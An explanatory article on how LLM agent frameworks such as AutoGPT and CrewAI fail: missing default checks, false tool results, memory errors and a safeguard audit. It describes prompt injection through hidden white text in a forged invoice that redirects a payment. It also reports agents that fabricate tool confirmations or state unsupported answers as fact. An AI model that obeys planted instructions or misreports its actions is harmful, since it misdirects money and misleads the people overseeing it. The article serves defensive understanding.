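# How LLM agent frameworks such as AutoGPT and CrewAI fail: unverified inputs, unchecked actions and errors that build up in memory

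## What is an agent framework, and how does its loop work?

An agent framework is software that runs a large language model in a loop, gives it tools to act with and keeps a memory of what it has done. Developers use frameworks to build agents, which are programs that take a goal in ordinary language, such as paying this week's invoices, and work towards it over many steps with little further instruction. AutoGPT and CrewAI, both from 2023, are well-known examples. Engineers also use "harness" and "scaffold" in much the same sense, for the code around the model.

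The language model at the centre of an agent framework is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what text comes next. Given a prompt, it writes a continuation and stops. On its own it cannot open a file or send money, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the prompt has to contain anything it should take into account. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of the field, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) write that a model that answers a single prompt has no lasting goal and does not act directly on other systems, whereas an agent makes a long series of decisions with side effects.

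### What the framework adds to the model

A tool is a function that the framework can run for the model, such as a web search, a file write or a payment. The framework lists the available tools in the prompt, with their names and the details each one needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format. The model doesn't run the function itself; ordinary code extracts the request from the text, runs the function and places whatever comes back, called the tool result, in the next prompt.

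The one test in this arrangement is whether the code can parse the request, and a request can pass that test and still make no sense. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen gives an example from 2023 in which an agent planning a child's birthday party asked to read a file named daughter_preferences.txt, which did not exist.

Memory comes in two kinds. Short-term memory is the history of the current task, which the framework copies into each new prompt until the prompt reaches the model's input limit. Long-term memory is stored outside the model, in a database or a plain file, and lasts from one task to the next. Some frameworks also run several agents at once and pass one agent's output to another.

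*Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks* (Rasheed, Sami and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before frameworks existed, developers had to program the order of steps, the record of progress and the messages between components from scratch, with little support for outside tools or lasting memory. A framework supplies these as reusable parts. Unless the developer changes them, its defaults also determine what happens to text as it passes from one part to the next.

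### One cycle in four stages

An agent repeats the same cycle until it reaches its goal, hits a limit or a person stops it. Hossain, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Containment Gap*, an audit of the safeguards in three frameworks, divide the cycle into four stages and write the first three as a formula:

action = E(B(P(o), m))

The formula reads from the inside out. The input, o, is a user's request, a document or the result of the last tool call. P converts it into a form the model can use. In the reasoning stage, B (for behaviour), the model combines the processed input with the memory, m, and chooses what to do. E carries out that choice by running a tool. U then updates the memory with the outcome, and the next cycle starts with a new o and the updated m.

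Three handovers connect the four stages, and a check could stand at each of them:

- **From input to reasoning.** Code could test whether a document or tool result is genuine, complete and in the expected form before the model sees it.
- **From reasoning to action.** Code could compare the requested action with fixed rules and block it if it breaks them.
- **From action to memory.** Code could test a note before storing it, and discard it if it fails.

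In the formula, P applies only to o. The memory m goes straight into B, so an entry stored in an earlier cycle does not go through the input check again when the agent recalls it. Unless the framework also checks entries when the agent reads them, it can catch a false entry only at the handover from action to memory.

Most agents of this type run their loop in a pattern called ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, requests one action, receives the result and then reasons again with that result in view. Alternating lets the model adjust its plan to what it finds, while the reasoning connects each action to the goal. Each result also steers the reasoning that follows, even when that result is wrong. The recorded sequence of thoughts, tool calls and results is called the agent's trace, and it is usually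 the first thing a developer reads when something has gone wrong.

This section divides the loop into four stages for convenience, but Qi and colleagues use five (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn). In their reflect stage, the agent evaluates its own outcomes and looks for errors. The four-stage version includes reflection in stage B because it is usually another call to a model. The choice matters a little because a diagram with a separate box for reflection appears to contain a check, even when only the model that made an error is looking for it.

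### A worked example: paying an invoice

A small company might have an agent with four tools, for reading documents, looking up suppliers in the company's ledger, making bank payments and saving notes to long-term memory. A bookkeeper asks the agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Northgate Paper, and to keep a note for next time. This example is invented but ordinary. AutoGPT's published list of integrations for its current product includes PayPal, for managing invoices and payments, and Mem0, a long-term memory for agents.

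When everything goes well, the agent needs four cycles.

| Cycle | Input (o) | Reasoning (B) | Action (E) | Memory update (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bookkeeper's request | The invoice has to be read first | Read the invoice | History now holds invoice 2291: 1,840 euros, account ending 4471 |
| 2 | The text of the invoice | The account should match the company's own record | Look up Northgate Paper in the ledger | History now holds the ledger entry: account ending 4471, invoice 2291 unpaid |
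| 3 | The ledger entry | The accounts match and the invoice is open, so payment is due | Pay 1,840 euros to the account ending 4471 | History now holds the bank's confirmation |
| 4 | The bank's confirmation | The payment went through, so a note is in order | Save a note | Long-term memory now holds: "Northgate Paper, account ending 4471, invoice 2291 paid" |

In the third cycle, the input o is the ledger entry, which P converts from a database record into text. B takes that text and the invoice, already in m, and produces a request to pay. E sends the request to the bank. U adds the confirmation to the history, so the fourth cycle starts with a record that the payment was made.

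The run is correct because of facts outside the loop: Northgate Paper did send the invoice, the ledger is up to date, the bank did move the money, and the note matches all of this. The framework verified none of these facts. The model compared the two account numbers only because its reasoning happened to lead to that step in the second cycle. If it had skipped the lookup and paid straight from the invoice, the framework's code would have run the payment the same way.

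Checks at the handovers would change that. Between input and reasoning, code could reject an invoice from an unknown sender. Between reasoning and action, a rule could allow payments only to accounts in the ledger, and only once per invoice number. Before the note reached long-term memory, code could compare its account number with the one in the bank's confirmation. Each check takes a few lines of ordinary code, but somebody has to decide on the rule. Rejecting unknown senders will also hold up the first invoice from a new supplier.

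### AutoGPT, the program and the platform

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, weeks after OpenAI published GPT-4. AutoGPT is a single agent that prompts itself. According to its documentation, a language model repeatedly decides what to do, and the results of its actions are fed back into the prompt. Chen spent an afternoon with the code shortly after the release, on behalf of the venture capital firm Sequoia, and called the loop a modified ReAct loop. Each prompt contained the original goal, a list of commands and as much of the history as would fit. The model answered with its "thoughts" and the next command. AutoGPT could then make another call, asking a model to judge whether the proposed action was good or bad, and why.

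The project's descriptions differ on how autonomous AutoGPT was. The early project page, AutoGPT's *Auto-GPT*, advertised GPT-4 "running fully autonomously". The documentation calls the agent semi-autonomous and states that the user has to authorise every action, with a plan to ask for consent only on selected actions later. Chen likewise found that the program paused after each loop for user input. In that mode, the user acted as a check between the original AutoGPT's reasoning and its actions, though users may not have read later requests as closely as the first.

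The name AutoGPT now also covers a different product. On 24 September 2024, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a system in which an agent is a workflow that the user designs. The user connects blocks on a screen, and each block performs a single action, such as sending an email, calling a model or testing a condition. An agent on the Platform need not contain a language model. In the invoice example, a user could place a condition block between the ledger lookup and the payment, so that the payment would go ahead only if the two account numbers matched, regardless of how a model interpreted them. The original program is now called AutoGPT Classic, and its maintainers no longer provide security support or update its dependencies.

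A finding about the self-prompting program of 2023 may therefore be wrong about a workflow that someone built by hand in 2025, so critics have to specify which AutoGPT they mean. The two have since become more similar. According to AutoGPT, the Platform's assistant, AutoPilot, can build agents from a description and execute blocks directly. The company's newest product is a set of AI "experts" with roles and instructions, which the company says customers can use without first building a workflow. A model again chooses many of the steps, so the older criticism is relevant again, but it needs new evidence.

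### CrewAI

CrewAI divides the work among several agents, which together form a crew. According to AI Engineer's *crewAI*, João Moura wrote it after experimenting with agents while working at the data company Clearbit, and founded a company around it with Rob Bailey in 2024. Insight Partners' *How CrewAI is orchestrating the next generation of AI Agents*, an investor's profile, dates the framework's completion to October 2023 and its open-source release to the following month. The developer gives each agent a role, a goal and a "backstory", a few sentences that tell the model what sort of specialist to imitate. The developer then writes tasks, each with a description and an expected output. In the sequential process, the tasks run in a fixed order and later agents work from the output of earlier ones. The hierarchical process adds a manager that delegates tasks and validates the results.

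A crew for the invoice might have a reader, a ledger clerk and a payments officer. Each would run its own loop, and the reader's summary would become part of the clerk's input. This adds handovers that a single agent does not have. If the reader copies the account number wrongly, the payments officer receives a tidy summary with the wrong number and may never see the invoice itself.

CrewAI's introduction to its code describes a second mode, Flows, alongside Crews. In a Flow, the developer's program sets the order of steps and the conditions for moving between them, much as on the AutoGPT Platform, and a crew can be one of the steps. The introduction gives the example of a market analysis that proceeds to a strategy only if a confidence score exceeds 0.8. Ordinary code outside the model applies this rule. The task asks the agents for an analysis "with confidence score", but the example never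 copies their score to the variable that the rule tests, which stays at its starting value of zero. Although this is only a teaching example, it shows that a check in code still depends on where its input comes from.

### The charge against the frameworks

Critics of agent frameworks hold that developers focus on the reasoning stage, refining prompts, roles, plans and self-criticism, while the other three stages go unchecked. Unless the developer configures a check, tool results enter the prompt, actions run and notes go into memory without one.

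In 2023, Chen made an early version of this complaint, writing that the agents reasoned fairly well but that their ability to act was still rudimentary. When a Twitter request returned an "unauthorized" error, the agent did not infer that logging in might help. Chen recommended input validation, guardrails and better handling of failed actions, and suggested temporarily removing some of AutoGPT's more powerful commands. He also thought better models were indispensable.

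Hossain and colleagues go further and argue that the root cause is a structural lack of enforced checks at the boundaries between stages. They say this explains why the same weaknesses recur across frameworks and models. Definitions in the field make their argument somewhat plausible. Rasheed and colleagues adopt one in which a framework is a toolkit of reusable components with built-in coordination and memory. Qi and colleagues, describing what a trustworthy agent minimally needs, add tool permissions, runtime safeguards, a channel for human approval and audit logs. But a definition doesn't show what any particular program does. The argument still needs evidence that the checks are missing by default, and that their absence causes the failures more than the model's own mistakes do.

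The invoice shows why the second point is hard to settle. If its account number is false, a better model might notice that it doesn't match the ledger and decline to pay, which suggests waiting for better models. But a rule that checked the number against the ledger between reasoning and action would stop the payment whether or not the model noticed, as long as the ledger was right.

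## What do AutoGPT and CrewAI check by default?

A default check runs as soon as a developer installs the framework, while an optional check has to be turned on or written first. In the invoice example, a rule against paying unknown accounts protects the company only if it is running when the agent requests the payment. AutoGPT and CrewAI change their defaults often, so any statement about those defaults needs a date.

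### AutoGPT Classic

The original program's main default check is that the user has to authorise every action, as AutoGPT's *Introduction* still stated in September 2026. In the invoice example, the program would stop before paying and wait for the bookkeeper to approve the payment.

A launch option called continuous mode removes that pause. As of November 2026, AutoGPT's user guide advises against the mode and warns that the agent may run forever or take actions that the user would not usually authorise. A companion setting caps the number of cycles but doesn't restrict what the agent does during them. The payment in the worked example came in the third cycle, so even a low cap would have allowed it.

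By default, Classic also confines the agent's file access to a folder called the workspace. AutoGPT recommends lifting this restriction only inside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can do no damage. Users can disable individual commands as well, such as those that run Python code, but they have to list them.

Users can also add "constraints" and "best practices" at launch. These resemble checks, but the program just inserts them into the prompt. A constraint such as "never pay an account that is missing from the ledger" is therefore advice to the model, and no code checks the payment against it. The self-critique that Chen described in 2023 also relied on the model's judgment, not a fixed rule.

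The documentation describes much less checking of tool results and memory. AutoGPT's documentation mentions no test that a tool result must pass before it enters the prompt. When a run ends, AutoGPT saves the agent's state, presumably including any errors, so that the user can resume it later. Users can keep copies of that state as checkpoints and return to one from before an error if they notice the error and can tell when it entered.

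### The AutoGPT Platform

On the Platform, the user can build checks into the workflow, such as a condition block before a payment. The company has also added checks around its assistant, AutoPilot. AutoGPT (2026) lists one among the changes made between 7 May and 10 June 2026, a step in which AutoPilot shows its plan for a new agent so that the user can review it before anything is built. The user reviews only the design at this step, so a bookkeeper who approves a plan to pay open invoices has not yet seen any particular invoice.

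According to the March release notes for *autogpt-platform-beta-v0.6.53* (2026), developers can filter which tools and blocks AutoPilot may use when it runs as part of a workflow. The same release added a dry-run mode, in which a language model simulates the blocks. A dry run could show, without moving any money, that a workflow has no ledger lookup, but it would miss an old account number in the ledger because a model would simulate the ledger entry too. Release notes list only changes, so the Platform may well have other approval steps.

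### Tool results in CrewAI

When a tool call fails, CrewAI by default records the failure, notifies any monitoring code and continues. CrewAI's *Tools*, as of September 2026, calls this policy "warn" and lists two alternatives. Under "ignore", the framework does nothing, and under "raise", it aborts. A developer can set the policy for one tool, a task, an agent or the whole crew, and the narrowest setting applies. A crew could therefore continue after a failed search but stop after a failed payment.

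All of this works only if the failure is explicitly reported. CrewAI records a failure when a tool raises an error or returns a special failure object, when a remote tool server marks its result as an error, or when the agent asks for a tool that doesn't exist or has reached its usage limit. CrewAI gives an example of a missed failure involving Slack, the messaging service. Slack can send a reply with the standard HTTP success code but put "channel_not_found" in the body. If the tool's author passes the reply on unchanged, the agent receives it as an ordinary result and the framework records the run as a success. According to CrewAI, the framework never guesses whether text looks like an error, because a tool may have good reason to return text about errors.

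A result can also be well-formed but false. If the ledger returns last year's account number for Northgate Paper, the call counts as a success under every policy. Developers can declare which fields a tool returns so that the model gets reliable field names, but a wrong account number still fits the field.

CrewAI's automatic checks deal more with length than with accuracy. Since release 1.15.29, an agent usually receives only a preview of any tool result that would take up more than a quarter of the model's input limit, and it has to request the rest in sections. When the history outgrows the limit, the framework summarises it. CrewAI warned in November 2026 that a summary can lose details such as exact quotes, so it could probably lose an account number too.

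CrewAI's spreadsheet feature has a stricter default. Once a developer installs it, the agent opens spreadsheets only at web addresses that appear in its own input, not at addresses that a model or tool has produced. It also refuses private and internal network addresses. This check on where an address comes from needs no configuration, but model output counts as input if the developer's code puts it there.

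### Actions in CrewAI

According to the June 2026 version of CrewAI's *Agents*, a new agent has no tools until the developer supplies some, and it cannot delegate work to other agents without permission. It has no time limit, but it must give its best answer after 20 iterations. CrewAI has removed a built-in tool for running code, which was off by default, and advises developers to use a separate sandbox service instead.

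Release 1.15.29 also added a check that nobody can switch off. It stops a task once an agent has made an identical tool call five times with the same result. This catches a stuck agent, but it would miss a duplicate payment with a differently worded reference, because that counts as a different call.

By default, CrewAI does not restrict whom an agent with a payment tool can pay or how much. The developer can add a restriction with a hook, a function that the framework runs at a fixed point in the loop. As of November 2026, CrewAI suggests using hooks to block a tool call, correct its arguments, limit how often a tool is called or ask a person for approval. When a hook blocks a call, the tool does not run, the agent receives a standard message that a hook blocked the call, and the run continues. The ledger rule from the invoice example would fit in a hook between reasoning and action.

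Hooks are also what CrewAI calls "fail-open" by default. If a hook crashes, the framework discards the error and lets the call through, so that one faulty hook cannot bring down a run. Only an explicit abort signal blocks the call. For example, if the ledger is offline when the hook tries to look up the supplier's account, the lookup raises an ordinary error, CrewAI discards it, and the payment goes ahead unchecked. The documentation warns developers about this, and they can easily prevent it by having the hook catch the error and abort. But a developer who tests the hook only while the ledger is working will see it block every bad payment and may conclude that it is sound.

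CrewAI's optional task guardrails check the finished output of a task before the next task receives it. The developer writes a guardrail either as a function or as a plain-language description, which the agent's own model uses to judge the output. If the output fails, the framework sends the reason back and the agent tries again, by default up to three times, according to CrewAI. The human_input setting, also optional, pauses the crew after a task and asks a person to accept or change the result, according to codehalwell's *Task API and process types*, an unofficial guide.

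If the task was to pay the invoice, both happen after the bank has moved the money. A careful developer would split the work into two tasks, one to prepare the payment and one to make it, and have a guardrail or a person check the payment in between.

Developers can also require a task's output to follow a set format. When an answer does not fit, CrewAI may prompt the model once more. If it still cannot convert the answer, it keeps the raw text and leaves the structured fields empty, so any code that uses those fields has to check for empty ones.

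### Memory writes in CrewAI

A crew has no long-term memory until the developer turns it on. After that, as CrewAI described the system in November 2026, a language model automatically breaks each task's output into separate facts when the task ends, and the crew stores them. Before the next task, the agent retrieves relevant facts and adds them to its prompt. All the agents in a crew share this memory unless the developer sets it up differently.

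CrewAI processes new memory entries mostly to keep the store tidy. A model assigns each fact a category and an importance score. If a new entry's similarity to an old one is above 0.85, the model decides whether to keep, update or delete the old entry and whether to add the new one. CrewAI describes no step that compares a fact with its source. Developers can optionally attach a source label to an entry or give an agent read-only access to shared memory. If the model's analysis fails, CrewAI stores the text anyway, with an importance score of 0.5.

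CrewAI's memory cleanup could make an error worse. Suppose a forged invoice leads an agent to save a note with a new account number for Northgate Paper. The new note would closely resemble the correct one from last month. CrewAI lists "outdated, superseded, or contradicted" as grounds for deleting an old entry, so it might delete the correct note.

When the agent searches its memory, CrewAI ranks the entries by a weighted combination of three values:

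score = w₁ × similarity + w₂ × 0.5^(age ÷ half-life) + w₃ × importance

Similarity measures how close an entry's meaning is to the search. The middle term starts at 1 for a new entry and halves with every half-life, and importance is the score the entry received when it was saved. The formula has no term for reliability, so a false entry ranks above an older true one if their similarity and importance are equal.

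### The audit by Hossain and colleagues

*The Containment Gap*, from June 2026, is a systematic attempt to score frameworks on such questions. Hossain and colleagues audited AutoGPT, LangChain (a library for building agents) and the OpenAI Agents SDK, which is OpenAI's own toolkit. They did not audit CrewAI. They drew up six principles for containing an agent:

1. **Separation of reasoning and execution.** A policy gate stands between the model's plan and the tools, and lets through only permitted actions.
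2. **Capability scoping.** Each session has a token that fixes which tools the agent may use, with what range of parameters, how often and until when.
3. **Memory integrity.** A function tests every write before it reaches long-term memory and discards those that fail.
4. **Layer-transition validation.** Security checks stand at every handover in the loop, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.
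5. **Authenticated communication.** Messages between agents carry credentials such as digital signatures, and the system quarantines any message without them.
6. **Runtime monitoring.** An anomaly detector follows the run as it develops and intervenes when something looks wrong.

Using official documentation, source code and published security studies, two raters gave each framework one of three marks on each principle: on by default, needs configuration, or absent. A third rater helped to settle disagreements. Over the 18 pairs of framework and principle, the raters' agreement came to a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for luck:

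κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With 18 pairs, 0.81 implies roughly two disagreements.

| Principle | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning and execution | Needs configuration | Absent | Needs configuration |
| Capability scoping | Needs configuration | Absent | Needs configuration |
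| Memory integrity | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Layer-transition validation | Needs configuration | Absent | Needs configuration |
| Authenticated communication | Absent | Absent | Needs configuration |
| Runtime monitoring | Needs configuration | Needs configuration | Needs configuration |

None of the three frameworks met any of the six principles by default. AutoGPT lacked five altogether, LangChain two and the OpenAI SDK one. Memory integrity was the only principle all three lacked, and the paper treats this as the most critical gap. It also reports experiments in which the missing checks let attacks through, though only on LangChain.

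### How far to trust the scores

The high kappa means that the two raters applied the rubric in much the same way, but their marks may still not fit the frameworks, and AutoGPT's are open to dispute. Hossain and colleagues do not specify whether they scored Classic or the Platform. Their note on the first principle reads "No policy layer; direct pass-through", which describes Classic in continuous mode. In its normal mode, Classic holds every command until the user approves it. The raters list human approval under runtime monitoring, but as something that needs configuration, whereas AutoGPT's documentation describes it as the ordinary way to run the program.

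The strict mark is defensible, because a user's "yes" is not a policy and the workspace folder limit covers much less than a token that applies to every tool. But the rubric has no mark for partial checks that are on by default, such as Classic's user approval and workspace limit.

The raters were more generous elsewhere. They gave LangChain "needs configuration" for runtime monitoring, although they noted that it has no anomaly detection. They gave the OpenAI SDK the same mark for authenticated communication, although they noted that it has no cryptographic verification. Stricter marking would move both frameworks closer to AutoGPT, so the counts of five, two and one depend partly on how strictly the raters marked.

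The finding on memory also combines two situations. LangChain and AutoGPT have memory but do not validate what goes into it. The OpenAI SDK was rated "absent" because it had no built-in memory layer. An agent without long-term memory cannot store a false entry there, but a developer who adds a database will also have to add validation.

The paper infers from the same counts that frameworks designed for more autonomy have fewer safeguards. Three frameworks are too few to support that, because two rankings of three items would match by chance one time in six. The paper also did not measure autonomy separately. CrewAI would have been a useful fourth case. Its late-2026 documentation suggests a result close to LangChain's on the same rubric. Its hooks and tool lists need configuration, and the documentation describes no testing of memory writes or signing of messages. The stop after five identical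 calls is a small piece of runtime monitoring that is on by default.

The paper acknowledges that its rubric records whether a mechanism exists, not how well it works. A CrewAI hook that lets payments through whenever the ledger is offline would get the same mark as one that blocks them. The paper also argues that a policy gate and validated memory writes together prevent a single poisoned entry from causing a lasting violation, but its proof sketch assumes that the validator rejects every harmful write.

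None of this overturns the main finding. AutoGPT's and CrewAI's own documentation also supports it, particularly on memory, where neither company describes checking by default whether a stored fact is true.

### Who should set the rules?

Framework makers can reasonably reply that they cannot know which suppliers a company pays, what sum is unusual or who may approve an exception, so they let developers add those rules, as CrewAI does with its hooks. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* likewise describes automatic checks that developers can add to inputs, outputs and tool behaviour, and pauses in which a person or a policy can reject a sensitive action. A default strict enough for a bank would obstruct a hobbyist's research agent, and many people would turn it off. Even the memory validator that Hossain and colleagues built for their simulated benefits office looked for wording that singled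 out groups of applicants, so it would be of little use to a company paying for paper.

Hossain and colleagues argue that safeguards that must be configured leave a predictable gap, especially where people without much expertise build systems for the public. They want sessions to start with every tool forbidden, gates to block any action outside a declared scope, and memory to block untrusted writes. CrewAI already does part of this, since its agents start without tools. But once a developer gives an agent a payment tool, the agent can use it for any amount and any account unless the tool's own code sets a limit.

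The makers' reply explains why no framework ships with a payment limit, but it is less convincing for rules that do not depend on the deployer's business. AutoGPT did not need to know anyone's policy to confine Classic to one folder, nor did CrewAI to stop an agent after five identical calls. The fail-open hook is a harder case. Letting a call through after the hook crashes is sensible for a web search but dangerous for a bank transfer, and the library cannot distinguish the two. A framework could, however, require developers to declare whether a tool's effects can be undone when they add it, and block the call after a crash if they cannot.

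## What happens when an agent believes tool results that nobody has verified?

AutoGPT and CrewAI do not check by default whether tool results are true, so the model may reason from a false result and act on it. A result can mislead the agent if the tool returned something false, an outsider planted instructions in the result, or the model made it up without running the tool.

| Problem | What happens in the invoice run | What the log shows |
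|---|---|---|
| False result | The ledger returns an account that Northgate Paper closed last year | A successful lookup |
| Planted instructions | Text in a forged invoice steers the payment to a stranger's account | A successful read and a successful payment |
| Tool never ran | The model writes its own bank confirmation, and no money moves | A finished task |

All three logs would look normal to the bookkeeper. Engineers call this kind of failure a silent error because it produces no error signal and the run continues as if the step had succeeded.

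### Why a plausible but false value passes

The framework adds a tool result to the agent's history in the same way whether it is true or false. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents in e-commerce, defines a silent error as a result that looks plausible, fits the expected format and carries no failure signal, but has the wrong meaning for the task. In the paper's example, a profile tool labels a user who mostly watches local football as interested in "blockchain", because an update gave too much weight to one video that mentioned it.

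Code that tests only the format lets such a value through, so the model has to notice it. Sometimes it can do this by estimating. It can work out that 120 times 131 is above 10,000 and doubt a calculator that returns 157. But it can't estimate an account number, because an account ending in 2086 is as plausible as one ending in 4471. To discover the mistake, the agent needs a second source, and it has to know which of the two to trust. If the invoice gives the new account and the ledger still gives the old one, a model may well trust the ledger because it is the company's own record. A rule that allows payments only to accounts in the ledger wouldn't catch this mistake, since it would approve a payment to the old account and block one to the new account.

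Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their test for a similar reason. An agent does not have the evidence it would need to recognise that a value is outdated.

Incomplete results cause the same problem. If the ledger returns only half of Northgate's payment records, invoice 2291 may look unpaid even though the company paid it last week. The agent would pay it again, and every step would follow logically from what it had read.

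These errors also happen outside experiments. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a production system in which an agent mistook a stored web error page for the content it wanted and wrote a confident analysis based on it. People reading the output were the first to catch 70% of the system's silent failures.

### How often agents notice

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test with a broken calculator. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, received 300 arithmetic problems, each with a wrong answer from the calculator. The wrong answers had a changed digit, too many or too few digits, or the opposite sign. The models' accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with their best results without the tool. They tended to copy the calculator's answer and invent a justification for it.

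When the models reasoned step by step, a short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject the calculator's output, rejection depended more on how different the digits looked than on the size of the error. This is a problem for account numbers, where one wrong digit can misdirect a payment.

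The calculator test involved older models and a single question at a time. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six newer models on 24 longer tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a trading service and a travel agency. In each faulty run, code between the agent and its tools introduced one fault. Three types of fault produced an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth type let the call succeed but altered the returned value, for instance by changing a number by 20 to 60 percent.

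Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where the tool had worked correctly, so some of the 58.8% may reflect general wariness rather than detection of the mistake. The three explicit faults scored within one point of each other, although they call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents react more to the error signal than to the content of the result.

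These percentages come from a separate model that read each reply and judged whether the agent had noticed the fault, so an agent that had doubts but didn't mention them counted as having missed it. The judging model agreed reasonably well with a human coder (kappa = 0.69), so the gap of more than 30 points is unlikely to be an artefact of the coding.

### What agents do with incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and compared each agent's final answer with a known correct one. Of the 2,100 runs with a fault, 17.3% ended with a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

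Agents gave confident wrong answers much more often when a tool returned partial data (38.3% of runs) than when the operating system denied access to a file (15.3%). In 78.1% of the runs with denied access, the agent reported that it could not get the data or gave no result. In one run with partial data, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half of the rows and added up only those. The 38.3% may be too low, since the fault left the data unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired.

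In what Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion", the agent accepts faulty data the first time it receives them and bases its answer on them. In 554 of the 609 runs where partial or malformed data appeared, the agent repeated the call no more than once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times mostly ended by admitting failure.

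To test whether the content was responsible, Kaynar and colleagues kept the task and the point of failure the same and varied only what the tool returned. Agents gave confident wrong answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, compared with 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% against 0%) but small for Llama-3.1-8B (37% against 33%), which apparently gave unsupported answers in either case.

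"Fabricate" is a harsh word for some of these runs. An agent that correctly adds up every row it received has invented nothing, even if rows are missing. The distinction affects the remedy. When Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to state a value that had not come from a tool, the overall rate of confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but the rate with partial data went from 38% to 40%. With partial data, the agents were already obeying the instruction, since the values they used did come from a tool.

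Kraishan likewise asked agents to check after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The detection rate for wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%, though the test used only one pair of models. The calculator warning may have worked because the model only had to judge one answer, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a plan to carry out.

More reasoning does not clearly solve the problem either. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, the rate of confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Yet Kraishan found that models built to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. The two findings are compatible because Kraishan prompted the ordinary models to work step by step too. Some written reasoning between calls appears to help, while models may use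 a longer deliberation phase mostly to plan the next action, though this is a guess because Kraishan compared only three pairs of models.

### How much damage one false value does

In Kraishan's experiments, a single false value appeared to do almost no harm. Runs with one wrong value reached the same final state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so the difference is within ordinary variation. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that silent errors roughly halved task success across ten recent models, and that agents handled them worse than open failures.

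The two tests placed their errors differently. Kraishan altered the first suitable call after a set point, whatever the value was for, and compared the state of the environment at the end, so the test missed cases where an agent only repeated a wrong number to the user. Zhang and colleagues picked values that a later step would use and that could plausibly change the outcome. At 167 points in nine e-commerce workflows already in use, they replayed a recorded run up to the chosen value and gave every agent the same history with the correct value, a false one or an open failure. A payment agent's situation is closer to the second test, because the agent pays the account number it reads.

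Zhang and colleagues also found that agents didn't always recover after noticing the problem. Some suspected the value but didn't fetch it again. Others fetched it again but still failed to carry the correction through to their answer.

### When the tool answers a different request

A tool can work correctly and still return the wrong result if the request changes before it reaches the tool. For example, a framework might shorten "Northgate Paper" to "Northgate" before searching the ledger, and the search might return the account of Northgate Packaging, which matches the shortened name.

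Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, found that the tool Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses to run shell commands altered 12.0% of the calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When the alteration affected backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the tool collection ToolUniverse, treats the agent, the connecting code, the outside service's interface and the tool as one chain, because a silent failure cannot always be traced to the tool alone.

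In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) estimated the effect of changing one detail in a model's first tool request. Gurram's code made the change before the tool ran, so that a question about London might fetch data for Manchester. Each altered run was paired with an unaltered run of the same task and model. Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% in the unaltered runs to 74.5% in the altered ones. In the pairs where the altered run made at least one tool call and no call failed validation, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%.

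The agents could have recovered by noticing that the result was for the wrong city and repeating the call. Of the 286 pairs that went from right to wrong, 157 did so because the agent never repeated the call with the correct detail. The starting error rate was high partly because Gurram's prompt listed the tools without the exact details each one needed, so the increase in errors is more informative than the totals.

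### Instructions hidden in the data

The errors so far have been accidents, but an outsider can also mislead the agent deliberately by writing something it will read. Prompt injection is text in a document or tool result that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In the invoice example, a fraudster could send a convincing copy of Northgate's invoice with an extra passage in white type. The bookkeeper would see a blank margin, but the document-reading tool would extract the passage with the rest of the text.

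Ordinary software largely avoids this problem by keeping commands and data apart. A conventional payment program reads the amount from one field and the description from another, and it treats whatever a supplier types into the description only as a description. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results as one sequence of text, and any part of it can influence what the model writes next. Frameworks label the parts, and developers train models to give some labels more weight than others. This training makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions, but the tendency is learned and can fail on wording that the training did not cover.

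The agent also cannot ignore every request in a tool result. If Northgate's real invoice includes a request for payment by the end of the month to the account ending 4471, the agent should consider both the deadline and the account number. The model has to decide, passage by passage, which requests are a normal part of the document. It has little to judge by except the wording, which the attacker chooses.

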